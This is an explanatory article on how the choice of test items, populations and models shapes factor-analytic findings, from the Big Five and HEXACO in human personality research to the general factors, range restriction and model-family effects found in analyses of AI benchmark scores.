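When Saucier kept only three factors, those from different selections of words correlated at 0.95 or more, so the selection hardly mattered. Some of this agreement comes from overlap, because the smaller selections were subsets of the 500 words and shared many of them. But Saucier also reviewed studies in nine languages, based on separately chosen words, and extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness appeared in every one. Broad factors draw on so many words that no single decision about which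 to include can remove them.

The dispute between five factors and six is partly about the same decisions. In 2004 Michael Ashton and colleagues compared word-based studies in seven languages and found six recurring factors, now known as HEXACO. The main addition is honesty-humility, which distinguishes sincere and modest people from sly and boastful ones. Only three of Peabody and Goldberg's 57 scales concerned honesty, morality or fairness. These scales formed a small factor when judges rated how similar the words were in meaning, but in ratings of real people they loaded on agreeableness and conscientiousness. More scales of this kind would have made an honesty factor more likely to appear.

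In *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, Saucier (2009) objects that the HEXACO synthesis left out studies with wider selections of words. However, those studies also yielded six recurring factors, and HEXACO matched them better than the Big Five did, so the six-factor result is not just an accident of one narrow selection. In *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, Saucier and Goldberg reviewed studies in English and 12 other languages and found that some languages reproduce the Big Five better than others.

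### When the Big Five fail to appear

Most tests of the Big Five outside the West use a translated questionnaire rather than local words. Its authors chose the items because they form five factors among people much like those they first studied, so a successful replication is weaker evidence than finding the same factors in a fresh set of words. A failure is harder to interpret, since the cause could be the items, the respondents or the interview. (The same questionnaires are now given to language models, where the respondent is stranger still.)

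Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, interviewed 632 Tsimane adults, who farm, hunt and fish in lowland Bolivia. Only about a quarter of Tsimane adults can read, and the participants averaged 1.2 years of schooling. An interviewer read out 43 of the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, in the Tsimane language. The researchers rotated the resulting factors to match those of American students as closely as possible and computed a *congruence coefficient*, which is 1 when two sets of loadings match perfectly. A good match is 0.90 or more, and the Tsimane average was 0.62.

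Gurven and colleagues found two coherent factors instead of five. One combined items on sociability and kindness, and the other was about hard work. *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* (van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues, 2018), which Gurven and von Rueden co-authored, later argued for a single general factor among the Tsimane.

Some of the failure clearly comes from the items. The Tsimane language has no word for "art" or "enthusiasm", and the researchers dropped "has an active imagination" because they could not find a wording that people understood consistently. "Is reserved" loaded on the same factor as "is talkative", probably because people took it to mean modest. The largest improvement, from a congruence of 0.62 to 0.76, came from removing the 16 reverse-scored items, which describe the opposite of the trait, such as "is shy" for extraversion.

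Reverse-scored items can cause trouble because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Suppose that, without this tendency, two items on the same trait would correlate at 0.3 and two items on different traits at 0. Suppose also that the tendency raises the correlation by 0.2 when two items are worded in the same direction and lowers it by 0.2 when one is reverse-scored. Two items on unrelated traits that are worded in the same direction then correlate at 0.2, while an item and a reverse-scored item on the same trait correlate at 0.1, so the items group by wording more than by trait. The items and the respondents produce this problem together. It does not fully explain the results among the Tsimane, though, because the congruence was 0.60 after a statistical correction for agreeing.

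Other checks suggested that the respondents were not the cause of the poor fit. The fit was 0.58 for Tsimane with some schooling and 0.63 for those without, and it was no better for those who spoke Spanish. But even the schooled Tsimane had mostly had little schooling, so this comparison is weak evidence about how a literate population would respond. Another 430 adults rated their spouses instead of themselves, and the fit was slightly worse, at 0.56. One interviewer conducted the main study, so the data cannot show how much the interview itself mattered.

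Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019) come closer to separating these causes in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). In 14 countries, they compared answers to the same 15 Big Five Inventory questions from face-to-face World Bank surveys and from visitors to a personality website. The average congruence with American data was 0.73 for the surveys and 0.90 for the website. With nine other surveys included, all 15 items grouped with the intended trait in only two of the 23 survey datasets, compared with 10 of the 14 website datasets.

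The questions were the same, so their content alone can't explain the gap. Translation might contribute, because the website offered only English, Spanish, German and Dutch, but the gap was about as wide in countries where the survey and website languages overlapped, such as Colombia (0.72 against 0.97). Six surveys that used all 44 items averaged 0.67, so a longer questionnaire did not help. The Tsimane result of 0.62 is far below the usual benchmark, but not far below that average, which comes from other surveys in poorer countries using the same inventory.

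Laajaj and colleagues found no single cause among the remaining explanations. About 81% of the website's visitors had been to college, compared with 25% of survey respondents, but restricting the surveys to college-educated people left the congruence at 0.73. In two studies that assigned interviewers at random, the interviewer's identity explained 9% of the variation in trait scores in Kenya and 3% in Colombia. In an experiment with 330 Colombian farmers, those who answered on paper gave somewhat more orderly answers than those who heard the questions from an interviewer, but the differences were not statistically significant. Website visitors also chose to take a personality test and wanted to know the result, which no survey can reproduce.

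Language and population are harder to separate in *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa*, a study from Burkina Faso. The 30 subscales of another Big Five questionnaire appeared to form five factors among people who answered in French, and three or four among those who answered in Mooré, a local language. In *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023) defend the five factors as a "near universal", a pattern with some exceptions. The website data fit that view but do not settle whether the exceptions reflect different personalities or poor measurement. A questionnaire built from Tsimane words would be a better test of this than another translation.

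### Where different batteries agree

Research on human intelligence has the best evidence that a result can survive a complete change of items. In *Just One g* (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues analyzed 436 adults who had taken three separate batteries, 42 tests in total. They extracted a general factor from each battery, and the three factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. In 2008 they repeated the analysis with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Nearly all the correlations were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar kinds of visual puzzle.

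An extension of the worked example shows why variety matters. Suppose that there are many abilities, that any two correlate at 0.5, and that two researchers each measure $m$ of them perfectly, with no overlap. Their total scores correlate at

$$\frac{0.5m}{1 + 0.5(m-1)} = \frac{m}{m+1},$$

which is Cronbach's formula with abilities in place of items. The correlation is 0.67 with two abilities each, 0.80 with four and 0.89 with eight, and it takes 19 to reach 0.95. Johnson and colleagues got higher figures from fewer abilities because they modeled the narrower factors separately and correlated the general factors themselves, not the total scores.

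Small batteries without that extra modeling do worse. Jason Major, Johnson and Thomas Bouchard (2011) drew random batteries of two, four and eight tests from the data behind the 2004 study and extracted one factor from each. They compared these factors with the general factor from a model of all the tests, and concluded that the small batteries' factors were not reliable enough for theoretical research. The general factor thus holds up across large, varied batteries, and studies of AI benchmarks have to meet that condition themselves.

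Item choice also stops affecting the loadings and correlations of the narrower factors once every ability in the domain has at least two distinct items (preferably more in real data, because of sampling error) and the analyst keeps factors of the same breadth each time. In the worked example, fitting two correlated factors to three verbal and three spatial items, to four and two, or to five and three always gives loadings of 0.775 and a correlation of 0.5 between the abilities, even though the eigenvalues differ. But the number of factors can still change. Even if a battery covers the whole domain, adding five vocabulary and five grammar items will produce more factors, so the number is meaningful only alongside a statement of how narrow a factor may be.

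## How the choice of models can produce a general factor

With the battery held fixed, the correlations still depend on which models are in the rows. Models usually come in groups, such as older and newer ones. The covariance of two tests (the average product of their deviations from the mean) splits exactly along group lines:

$$\text{total covariance} = \text{average covariance within groups} + \text{covariance between group means}$$

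Dividing a covariance by the standard deviations of the two tests gives their correlation.

Suppose two equally large generations of models take four tests, and scores on the tests are uncorrelated within each generation. A model that beats its contemporaries at algebra, for example, is no more likely to beat them at reading. Scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 within a generation, and the newer generation averages 30 points higher on all four, so each generation's average is 15 points from the overall mean. The difference between generations adds 15² = 225 to the variance of each test and to the covariance of each pair. Differences within generations add 100 to each variance and nothing to the covariances. Across all the models, any two tests therefore correlate at 225/325 = 0.69, and the first principal component accounts for 77% of the variance. Within one generation, it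 accounts for 25%, the lowest possible share with four tests.

A single factor that loads 0.83 on every test reproduces the pooled correlations exactly, so neither a retention rule nor a test of fit would reveal a problem, even though the factor mostly reflects which generation a model belongs to.

The mix of models matters too. If a share $p$ of the models is old and the generations are $d$ standard deviations apart, the correlation is

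$$r = \frac{p(1-p)d^2}{1 + p(1-p)d^2}.$$

With the same 30-point gap ($d = 3$), a table with one old model for every nine new ones still gives a correlation of 0.45.

This explains why the positive manifold in the earlier table of eight models disappeared without the four weaker ones. Models A to D average 75 on every test and models E to H average 45. The sums of products behind two of the correlations split as follows:

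| Pair | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and geometry | 1,800 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Algebra and reading | 1,800 | −800 | 1,000 |

Within either group, the first component is mathematics minus language, and it explains 80% of the variance. The general factor came entirely from putting strong and weak models in one table.

Real benchmark tables often span several generations of models. Epoch AI, a research group, compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Epoch AI takes this as a sign of a common factor, but warns that sparse data over a wide range of dates raise the correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

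### When the models are too alike

The opposite problem is *range restriction*. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general ability with a variance of 0.6 and a test-specific part with a variance of 0.4, so any two tests correlate at 0.6. A researcher then keeps only the leading models, among which the variance of general ability is a quarter as large, or 0.15. The correlation falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.40) = 0.27, and the share of variance explained by the first component of four tests falls from 70% to 45%, even though a given difference in general ability still changes each score by the same amount.

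Selecting models by their average score can even make correlations negative. Models A to D all have the same average, so if one of them scores higher than another on one test, it must score lower on a different test.

Psychologists have argued about range restriction for decades. Charles Spearman found that mental tests correlated at 0.78 on average in a group of low ability and at 0.47 in a group of normal ability. The idea that a general factor matters less among more able people became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) recounts Arthur Jensen's objection that the more able groups in such studies generally vary less, which lowers their correlations anyway. In a 1995 experiment, Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov gave the more able group harder problems, and that group then showed the higher correlations.

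Hernández-Orallo saw a similar pattern in 23 game-playing programs. Correlations were lower when recomputed within narrower bands of average score, and differences in variance between the bands explained most of the pattern.

If a test is too easy, most models score just below the maximum, which restricts the range on that test alone. Such ceilings, and the floors on hard tests, can also create extra factors. Suppose a single ability determines every result in a battery of six tests. Weak models fail all six, medium models pass only the three easy ones, and strong models pass all six. With equal numbers of each, the easy tests correlate perfectly with one another, as do the hard tests, but an easy test and a hard test correlate at only 0.5. The eigenvalues are 4.5 and 1.5, so the Kaiser rule keeps two factors. If only a tenth of the models are medium and the rest are split evenly between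 weak and strong, the correlation between easy and hard tests rises to 0.82, the second eigenvalue drops to 0.55, and the rule keeps one factor.

### Is the general factor only model size?

Models also differ in size, and larger ones tend to do better on most tests. Kearns examined this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between pairs of subtasks was 0.64. The lowest was 0.11, between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying, and the highest was 0.93, between two tasks about recalling the attributes of listed objects.

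To control for size, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts each subtask's score from the logarithm of the model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in its network). Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. After the scores predicted from size were subtracted, the average correlation between subtasks was 0.48, and some correlations became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34.

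Kearns then compared ordinary factor analysis with a "structured capabilities model". The structured model differs in two ways. It lets parameter count influence the factors, and it replaces each score $B$ with a transformed score proportional to

$$\log\frac{B - c}{1 - B},$$

where $c$ is the score from guessing. The transformation stretches differences near the floor and the ceiling. With five answer options, going from 90% to 95% counts about three times as much as going from 55% to 60%. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation but without parameter count.

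| Analysis | Shares of common variance, largest factors | $R^2$ of each factor with parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scores | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Transformed scores | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
| Transformed scores and parameter count | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the plain analysis is an illusory proxy for scale, and that so is the general factor David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024. The results support a weaker claim, because three quarters of the average correlation remains after controlling for parameter count, and more than half of the variance in the dominant factor is unrelated to parameter count. The factor's disappearance also has more to do with floors and ceilings in the scores than with model size. It disappears as soon as the scores are transformed, before parameter count enters the model, and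 adding parameter count then changes the shares by at most one percentage point.

The general factor may not really have disappeared. Kearns's models allow the factors to correlate, and a general factor can appear as correlations among the other factors, as it did in the oblique solution of the four-test example. Three factors that all rise with parameter count are likely to correlate with one another.

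The content of the three factors raises a similar doubt. Simple counting and parsing tasks load on the first factor, and scores on it start to rise in small models. Tasks such as detecting sarcasm load on the second, which rises later. Tasks that require tracking objects through several steps load on the third, which appears mostly in the largest models. These could be distinct capabilities, as Kearns suggests, but a single ability can also produce factors that appear in order of model size when tests differ in difficulty. The transformation should reduce that effect but may not remove it.

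Parameter count carries information about the scores, since adding it improved the two measures that weigh fit against complexity, although absolute fit was slightly worse. It is an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much data developers trained them on. A better measure might remove more of the remaining 0.48. But if being larger gives models more of some general ability, then showing that size and the ability go together does not make the ability illusory. Kearns notes that the analysis cannot support causal claims.

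### A rise and fall based on few models

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models into periods by release date and calculated the first principal component within each period. The four benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
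| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, models improved together while every developer took the same approach of building larger networks, then diverged as developers began to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, a 2025 paper that has since been revised, already cites the fall from 92% to 64% as evidence that scaling has made models more specialized.

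The last figure cannot support that conclusion, because it comes from only four models. A table with one row per model always has fewer eigenvalues above zero than rows, so with two models the first component accounts for 100% of the variance, whatever the scores. With three models it accounts for at least 50%, and with four at least 33%. Random data usually give much more than the minimum. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on the four benchmarks, which destroys any real relation between the benchmarks, the first component reached 64% in one table out of 20. With four models, such shares would occur by chance more often. Parallel analysis was not possible with four models, so Krakauer treats the result for the last period as descriptive.

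The figures are also too imprecise to establish a decline. If the four models were a random sample, a single correlation of 0.43 among them would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to 0.98, which includes the 0.90 of the earlier period. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for the last period and 1.24 for the first, both above the lenient Kaiser threshold of 1. However, the eigenvalues in each period add up to more than four, the number of benchmarks. When they are rescaled to add up to four, the second eigenvalues become 1.41 and 0.83, so only the last period's is above the threshold.

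Another comparison has somewhat more data and adds a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. It includes seven models in each of the two middle periods, and the first component's share falls from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. Both shares are well above chance. Krakauer attributes the drop to real divergence between models, arguing that six months leave little room for a trend over time. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and included the weakest of the 19 models with complete data. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and the best general-knowledge scores levelled off near an estimated ceiling of 94%. Range restriction and ceilings would therefore lower the first component's share even if the models had not become more specialized. This drop is another example of Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and Jensen's objection applies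 to it.

The result also depends on how the models are grouped. When Krakauer added models one by one in order of release instead of separating the periods, the first component of the four-benchmark battery explained more than 90% of the variance throughout, and its loadings hardly changed. Even with the science benchmark included, adding one model never rotated the component by more than 6.4 degrees, the shift produced by DeepSeek V3. Krakauer calls this a "great rotation", but it corresponds to a congruence coefficient of 0.994 (the cosine of 6.4 degrees), far above the usual threshold of 0.90.

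### Specialists, copies and people

Sets of programs do not always show a positive manifold. Hernández-Orallo studied 23 programs from a 2015 competition for general video-game playing, with data on 49 games of five levels each. The average correlation between the 245 game levels was only 0.106, and one factor explained 22% of the variance. Different programs did best on different games. A floor effect probably lowered the average correlation somewhat, because there were some levels that every program failed completely. Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to the scores so that correlations could be calculated for those levels, which meant that after standardization they contained only noise.

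In a second experiment, 400 randomly generated programs moved around 256 simple artificial worlds, where the reward was higher when more of the surrounding cells contained a 1. Although nobody had designed these programs to be good at anything, the average correlation was 0.125, and 91% of the correlations were positive. This weak general factor arose because every world used the same scoring rule, so programs that tended to write 1s did well almost everywhere. When Hernández-Orallo reversed the reward in half of the worlds and generated 256 new programs that could observe their rewards, the average correlation fell to 0.004.

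A general factor is therefore a property of a set of entities on a set of tasks, not of a single agent. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, point out that adding several copies of one specialized agent can change the result dramatically, and that copying is easy with AI systems. Suppose mathematics and language scores correlate at 0.6 across many models, with averages of 50 and standard deviations of 10. A researcher adds copies of one model that scores 80 in mathematics and 20 in language, until they make up a tenth of the table. The decomposition then gives a covariance of 0.9 × 60 − 0.09 × 900 = −27 and a variance of 0.9 × 100 + 0.09 × 900 = 171 for each test, so the correlation falls to −0.16. If the original models stay the same but the copied model scores 80 on both tests,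 the correlation rises to 0.79.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose measuring generality for each agent separately. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that an agent solves. Its *capability* $\Psi$ is the area under this curve, and its *generality* is the reciprocal of a quantity called spread:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}.$$

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability of 5 and a spread of 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10 also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2.

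This measure can disagree with factor analysis. In a maze test with 496 people, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. The measure doesn't depend on the population of agents, but it does need an independent and defensible scale of task difficulty, and the choice of scale can matter. Across 419 programs that classified iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 under one scale and 0.11 under another.

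Including people in the table can also change its dimensions, because their profile is very different from that of current models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An extension from September 2026 adds nine tiers of human test-takers, from an average person to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both patterns. Because people average higher on the puzzles and models average higher on the science questions, the covariance between the group averages in the decomposition is negative.

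The extended index has four dimensions: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and older question-answering tests. The data alone do not determine these dimensions. Only 6% of the cells in the table contain a score, and repeated runs of the analysis at first produced two different sets of dimensions. All runs agreed on one set only after the developers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every dimension, and that each new release in a model family is likely to improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently.

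The question-answering dimension also shows how a grouping of models can be mistaken for a skill. The benchmarks that define the dimension most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024, so it may partly reflect when developers stopped using those tests.

### Why fine-tunes are not independent rows

Real data often include copies of models, though the copies are usually inexact. Developers often take an existing *base model* and *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller set of data. The leaderboard Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures. A fine-tuned model keeps much of its base model's ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that further training does not eliminate the advantage of larger base models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that requires a lot of knowledge.

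This makes the correlations less precise than the number of rows suggests. Suppose a table has $N$ rows, with $m$ fine-tunes of each base model, and a share $\rho$ of the variance on each benchmark lies between base models. If two benchmarks are truly unrelated, the correlation that appears between them by chance is as large as it would be with

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho^2}$$

independent models. For 50 base models with 20 fine-tunes each and $\rho = 0.8$, the 1,000 rows are worth only 76. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.03.

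Parallel analysis normally generates random tables with independent rows. In this example, it would compare the real eigenvalues with those from 1,000 unrelated models. This sets the threshold too low, so chance similarities between families can look like factors. Kearns used parallel analysis on all 4,395 models to choose five factors, so the large number of models is weaker evidence for that number of factors than it seems.

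Model families of unequal size also bias the results. If hobbyists make hundreds of versions of one popular base model, its strengths and weaknesses affect the correlations as the copied specialist's did, and collecting more models from the same leaderboard does not correct this. A researcher can keep one model per family or give each family equal weight, but this changes the question from how the models on a leaderboard differ to how base models differ. The two questions can have different answers. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of common variance by 24.1 percentage points when the rows were base models and by 14.9 points when they were separate configurations of models.

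### Progress as nuisance or as subject

Krakauer made a similar adjustment by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only the deviations from it. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each benchmark. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All the correlations remained positive, and parallel analysis still supported one factor. General progress explains part of this general factor, but most of it remains when models are compared with what was typical at their release.

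Whether to adjust for time depends on the question. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, which is not evidence of a common ability. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether models that are unusually good at mathematics for their time are also unusually good at programming should remove the effect of time. But newer models are more capable, just as 14-year-olds know more words than 4-year-olds. Someone forecasting how much programming will improve if mathematics keeps improving needs the variation that the adjustment removes.

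The adjustment can also remove a real general ability. Suppose more computing power makes models better at everything, and developers have used more of it every year. Release date then tracks computing power, so controlling for date removes much of the evidence for a general ability. Alternatively, suppose separate teams improved mathematics and programming at the same pace, with no ability in common. Both histories can produce the same scores, and the second becomes more plausible when developers train models with known benchmarks in mind. To distinguish them, researchers would need cases where a developer deliberately improved one ability and then measured whether the others changed.

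## Which benchmarks are included and how many capabilities are found

The studies that found one, three and eight capabilities in language models used different tests and different models. Burnell and colleagues analyzed a 2023 table of 29 models and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word of a text). A year later, Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They found a general factor and a narrower one that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

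In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI ran a newer principal component analysis on the benchmark scores it collects. Two analyses from 2026 include safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses to help someone commit a crime. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, used only safety benchmarks. Two of its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. *BenchMIRT*, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, combined safety benchmarks with reasoning benchmarks.

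| Study | Models | Items | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | 3 factors |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 benchmarks | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Parallel analysis | 1 large component, 1 borderline |
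| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 of 192 | 8 safety benchmarks | Fit measures and parallel analysis | 3 factors |
| Ai2 | 100 | 6 reasoning and 10 safety benchmarks | None stated | 2 dominant dimensions |

None of these studies changed the set of benchmarks, kept the models and the retention rule the same, and recounted the factors. Maimon and colleagues came closest by removing each of their 44 benchmarks in turn and refitting. The factors rotated by at most 2.4 degrees, but they extracted eight factors each time, so the number could not change. Explaining the different counts therefore requires comparing the data each study analyzed.

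### What each battery contained

The language-modeling factor of Burnell and colleagues is based on four of their 27 tasks. Three measure how well a model predicts the next word in a collection of texts, such as tweets, and the fourth, BLiMP, tests grammar. Maimon and colleagues also used BLiMP but no benchmark of next-word prediction, and BLiMP loaded 0.57 on a factor for short inferences and bias. The ten benchmarks of Haznitrama and colleagues include no tasks like these. An ability with only one test in the battery cannot form its own factor, as with the single spatial item in the earlier worked example.

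The choice of models probably contributed to this difference too. Developers often give models *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches them to carry out requests. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with language modeling and at 0.44 with reasoning, so it helped separate the two factors. Only eight of their 29 models had it, while all 60 models in the later study did, so the later data would have lacked part of the contrast between the factors even with the same four tasks.

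Comprehension seems to have split because the later battery, from Maimon and colleagues, tested it more thoroughly. That battery includes more than half of the tasks from the 2023 study. In the 2023 study, judging film reviews (IMDB), choosing the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and summarizing news articles (XSum) all loaded at least 0.84 on comprehension. The later battery added many short classification tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. IMDB and HellaSwag then loaded about 0.8 on a factor with those short tasks, while XSum loaded 0.86 on a separate factor for reading long documents. In the worked example, verbal ability split in the same way once the battery had five vocabulary and five grammar items.

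The format of the answers may have widened this split. Maimon and colleagues report that tasks with a fixed set of answers mostly load on different factors from tasks where the model writes text that another language model grades. They also found that easy benchmarks, on which most models do well, load on one factor, while harder ones form their own factors. Since difficulty alone can split a single ability into separate factors, the eight factors do not necessarily represent eight different skills.

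The battery of Haznitrama and colleagues is much narrower. It covers science questions, mathematics, programming, instruction following and similar tasks, and every benchmark loads between 0.77 and 0.94 on the single factor. GPQA Diamond, a selection of graduate-level science questions, has the highest loading. But in the 44-benchmark study, GPQA loads 0.68 on a specialized factor for graduate-level reasoning. Graduate-level science questions can thus be the best measure of general capability in one battery and a marker of a narrow skill in another.

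Haznitrama and colleagues argue that many standard benchmarks measure the same thing, and they adapted three tests from neuropsychology to measure something else. In Raven's matrices, a model works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing cell. In a spatial memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. In a card-sorting test, it infers a sorting rule from feedback and has to notice when the rule changes.

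Ten models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, which suggests that the general factor extends to unfamiliar tasks. However, scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the same benchmark averages. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, solved 49% of the image puzzles and GPT-5 solved 28%, where guessing would give 12.5%.

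This could indicate a second factor for visual reasoning, but ten models are too few to tell. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.09 runs from −0.57 to 0.68. The image puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI 2 while the other five scored below 10%, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.65. Haznitrama and colleagues did not add the new tests to their factor analysis, so their study does not show whether a broader battery would still yield one factor.

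### What comes from the rule or the models

The retention rule probably does not explain why Haznitrama and colleagues found only one factor. That factor accounts for 7.5 of the total variance of 10, which leaves at most 2.5 for the other nine eigenvalues. Even the lenient Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, would most likely have kept only one, because the second eigenvalue would have to be more than 40% of the remainder to pass that threshold.

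Maimon and colleagues' count of eight factors depends more on the rule used to choose the number. In random tables with 60 rows and 44 columns, the eighth-largest eigenvalue is about 1.9, so parallel analysis would have required nearly twice as much variance from an eighth factor as the Kaiser rule did. One of the eight, for social and ethical judgment, has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variance on any benchmark. The results also depended on whether the researchers extracted factors or principal components from the table, with congruence between the two ranging from 0.29 to 0.93. They describe eight as a balance between statistical support and ease of interpretation rather than as the one correct number.

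Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about rules for choosing the number of factors, because they applied several to the same models. With one score per model on each of eight benchmarks, parallel analysis kept three factors, but the version based on principal components kept two. When they analyzed the 5,055 individual questions, a criterion that penalizes complexity selected two dimensions, predictions for left-out models improved substantially up to three, and another form of parallel analysis gave an upper limit of 22. They describe the results with three factors but treat only "at least two" as firmly established.

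A few unusual models can also have a large effect on the results. Burnell and colleagues published every model's score on each factor, so each model's share of the variance can be calculated. Two large versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored more than three standard deviations above the mean on reasoning, while the next highest model scored 1.04 above it. These two account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores. On language modeling, the smallest version of InstructGPT alone accounts for 56%. The researchers also found three factors using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, but they used the same 29 models, so this check cannot show whether the same factors would appear without these three.

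Gemini 1.5 Pro is a similar outlier in Maimon and colleagues' study. It scores 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on their factor for truthful instruction-following and accounts for about 45% of the variance in that factor's scores. Their result held up when they removed a random 30% of the models, although each refit again extracted eight factors.

Many of their models were specialists, which matters more for the number of factors. They report that model size clearly mattered for only one factor, and that on the other seven the best models were mostly small ones whose training data resembled the tests. The T0 models, for instance, did well at reading long documents, and their developers had trained them on several of the question-answering and summarization datasets in the battery. The researchers worked out these explanations after seeing the results. If the explanations are right,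 some of the eight factors reflect which training data the models had in common. Haznitrama and colleagues had more general-purpose models, so they might have found fewer than eight factors even with the same 44 benchmarks.

### One ability or many that improve together

Epoch AI found that the first component accounts for about half the variance in its data and has positive weights on the benchmarks. The second component was borderline in the parallel analysis. It has positive weights on tasks where a model operates a computer or works in a simulated company, and negative weights on video understanding, visual physics puzzles and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

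This component may reflect differences between two model families as much as between two kinds of skill. Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five most similar models, which could have strengthened the component. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably often other Claude models, so filling gaps this way would make families look more uniform than they are.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Models still improve at everything because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on each ability.

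As with the two histories of progress described earlier, benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Suppose every benchmark depends on its own ability, developers pay for each ability separately, and those with larger budgets spend more on all of them. If budget size accounts for 60% of the variance on each benchmark and the rest is independent across benchmarks, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.6. A general ability that accounted for 60% of the variance would give the same correlation matrix. The general factor would be real in both cases, but in the contingent world it would measure developers' budgets.

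Performance on tasks that developers have not worked on would also improve if models had a general ability, but would lag if they had separate abilities. A battery of well-known benchmarks can't distinguish these possibilities, because developers have reasons to improve their models on those benchmarks.

Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and other long tasks, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data might be stronger evidence, though Epoch AI notes that such training could generalize well to other tasks. The small specialized models in the study by Maimon and colleagues also fit the contingent world, but they are weak evidence about large models with much broader training.

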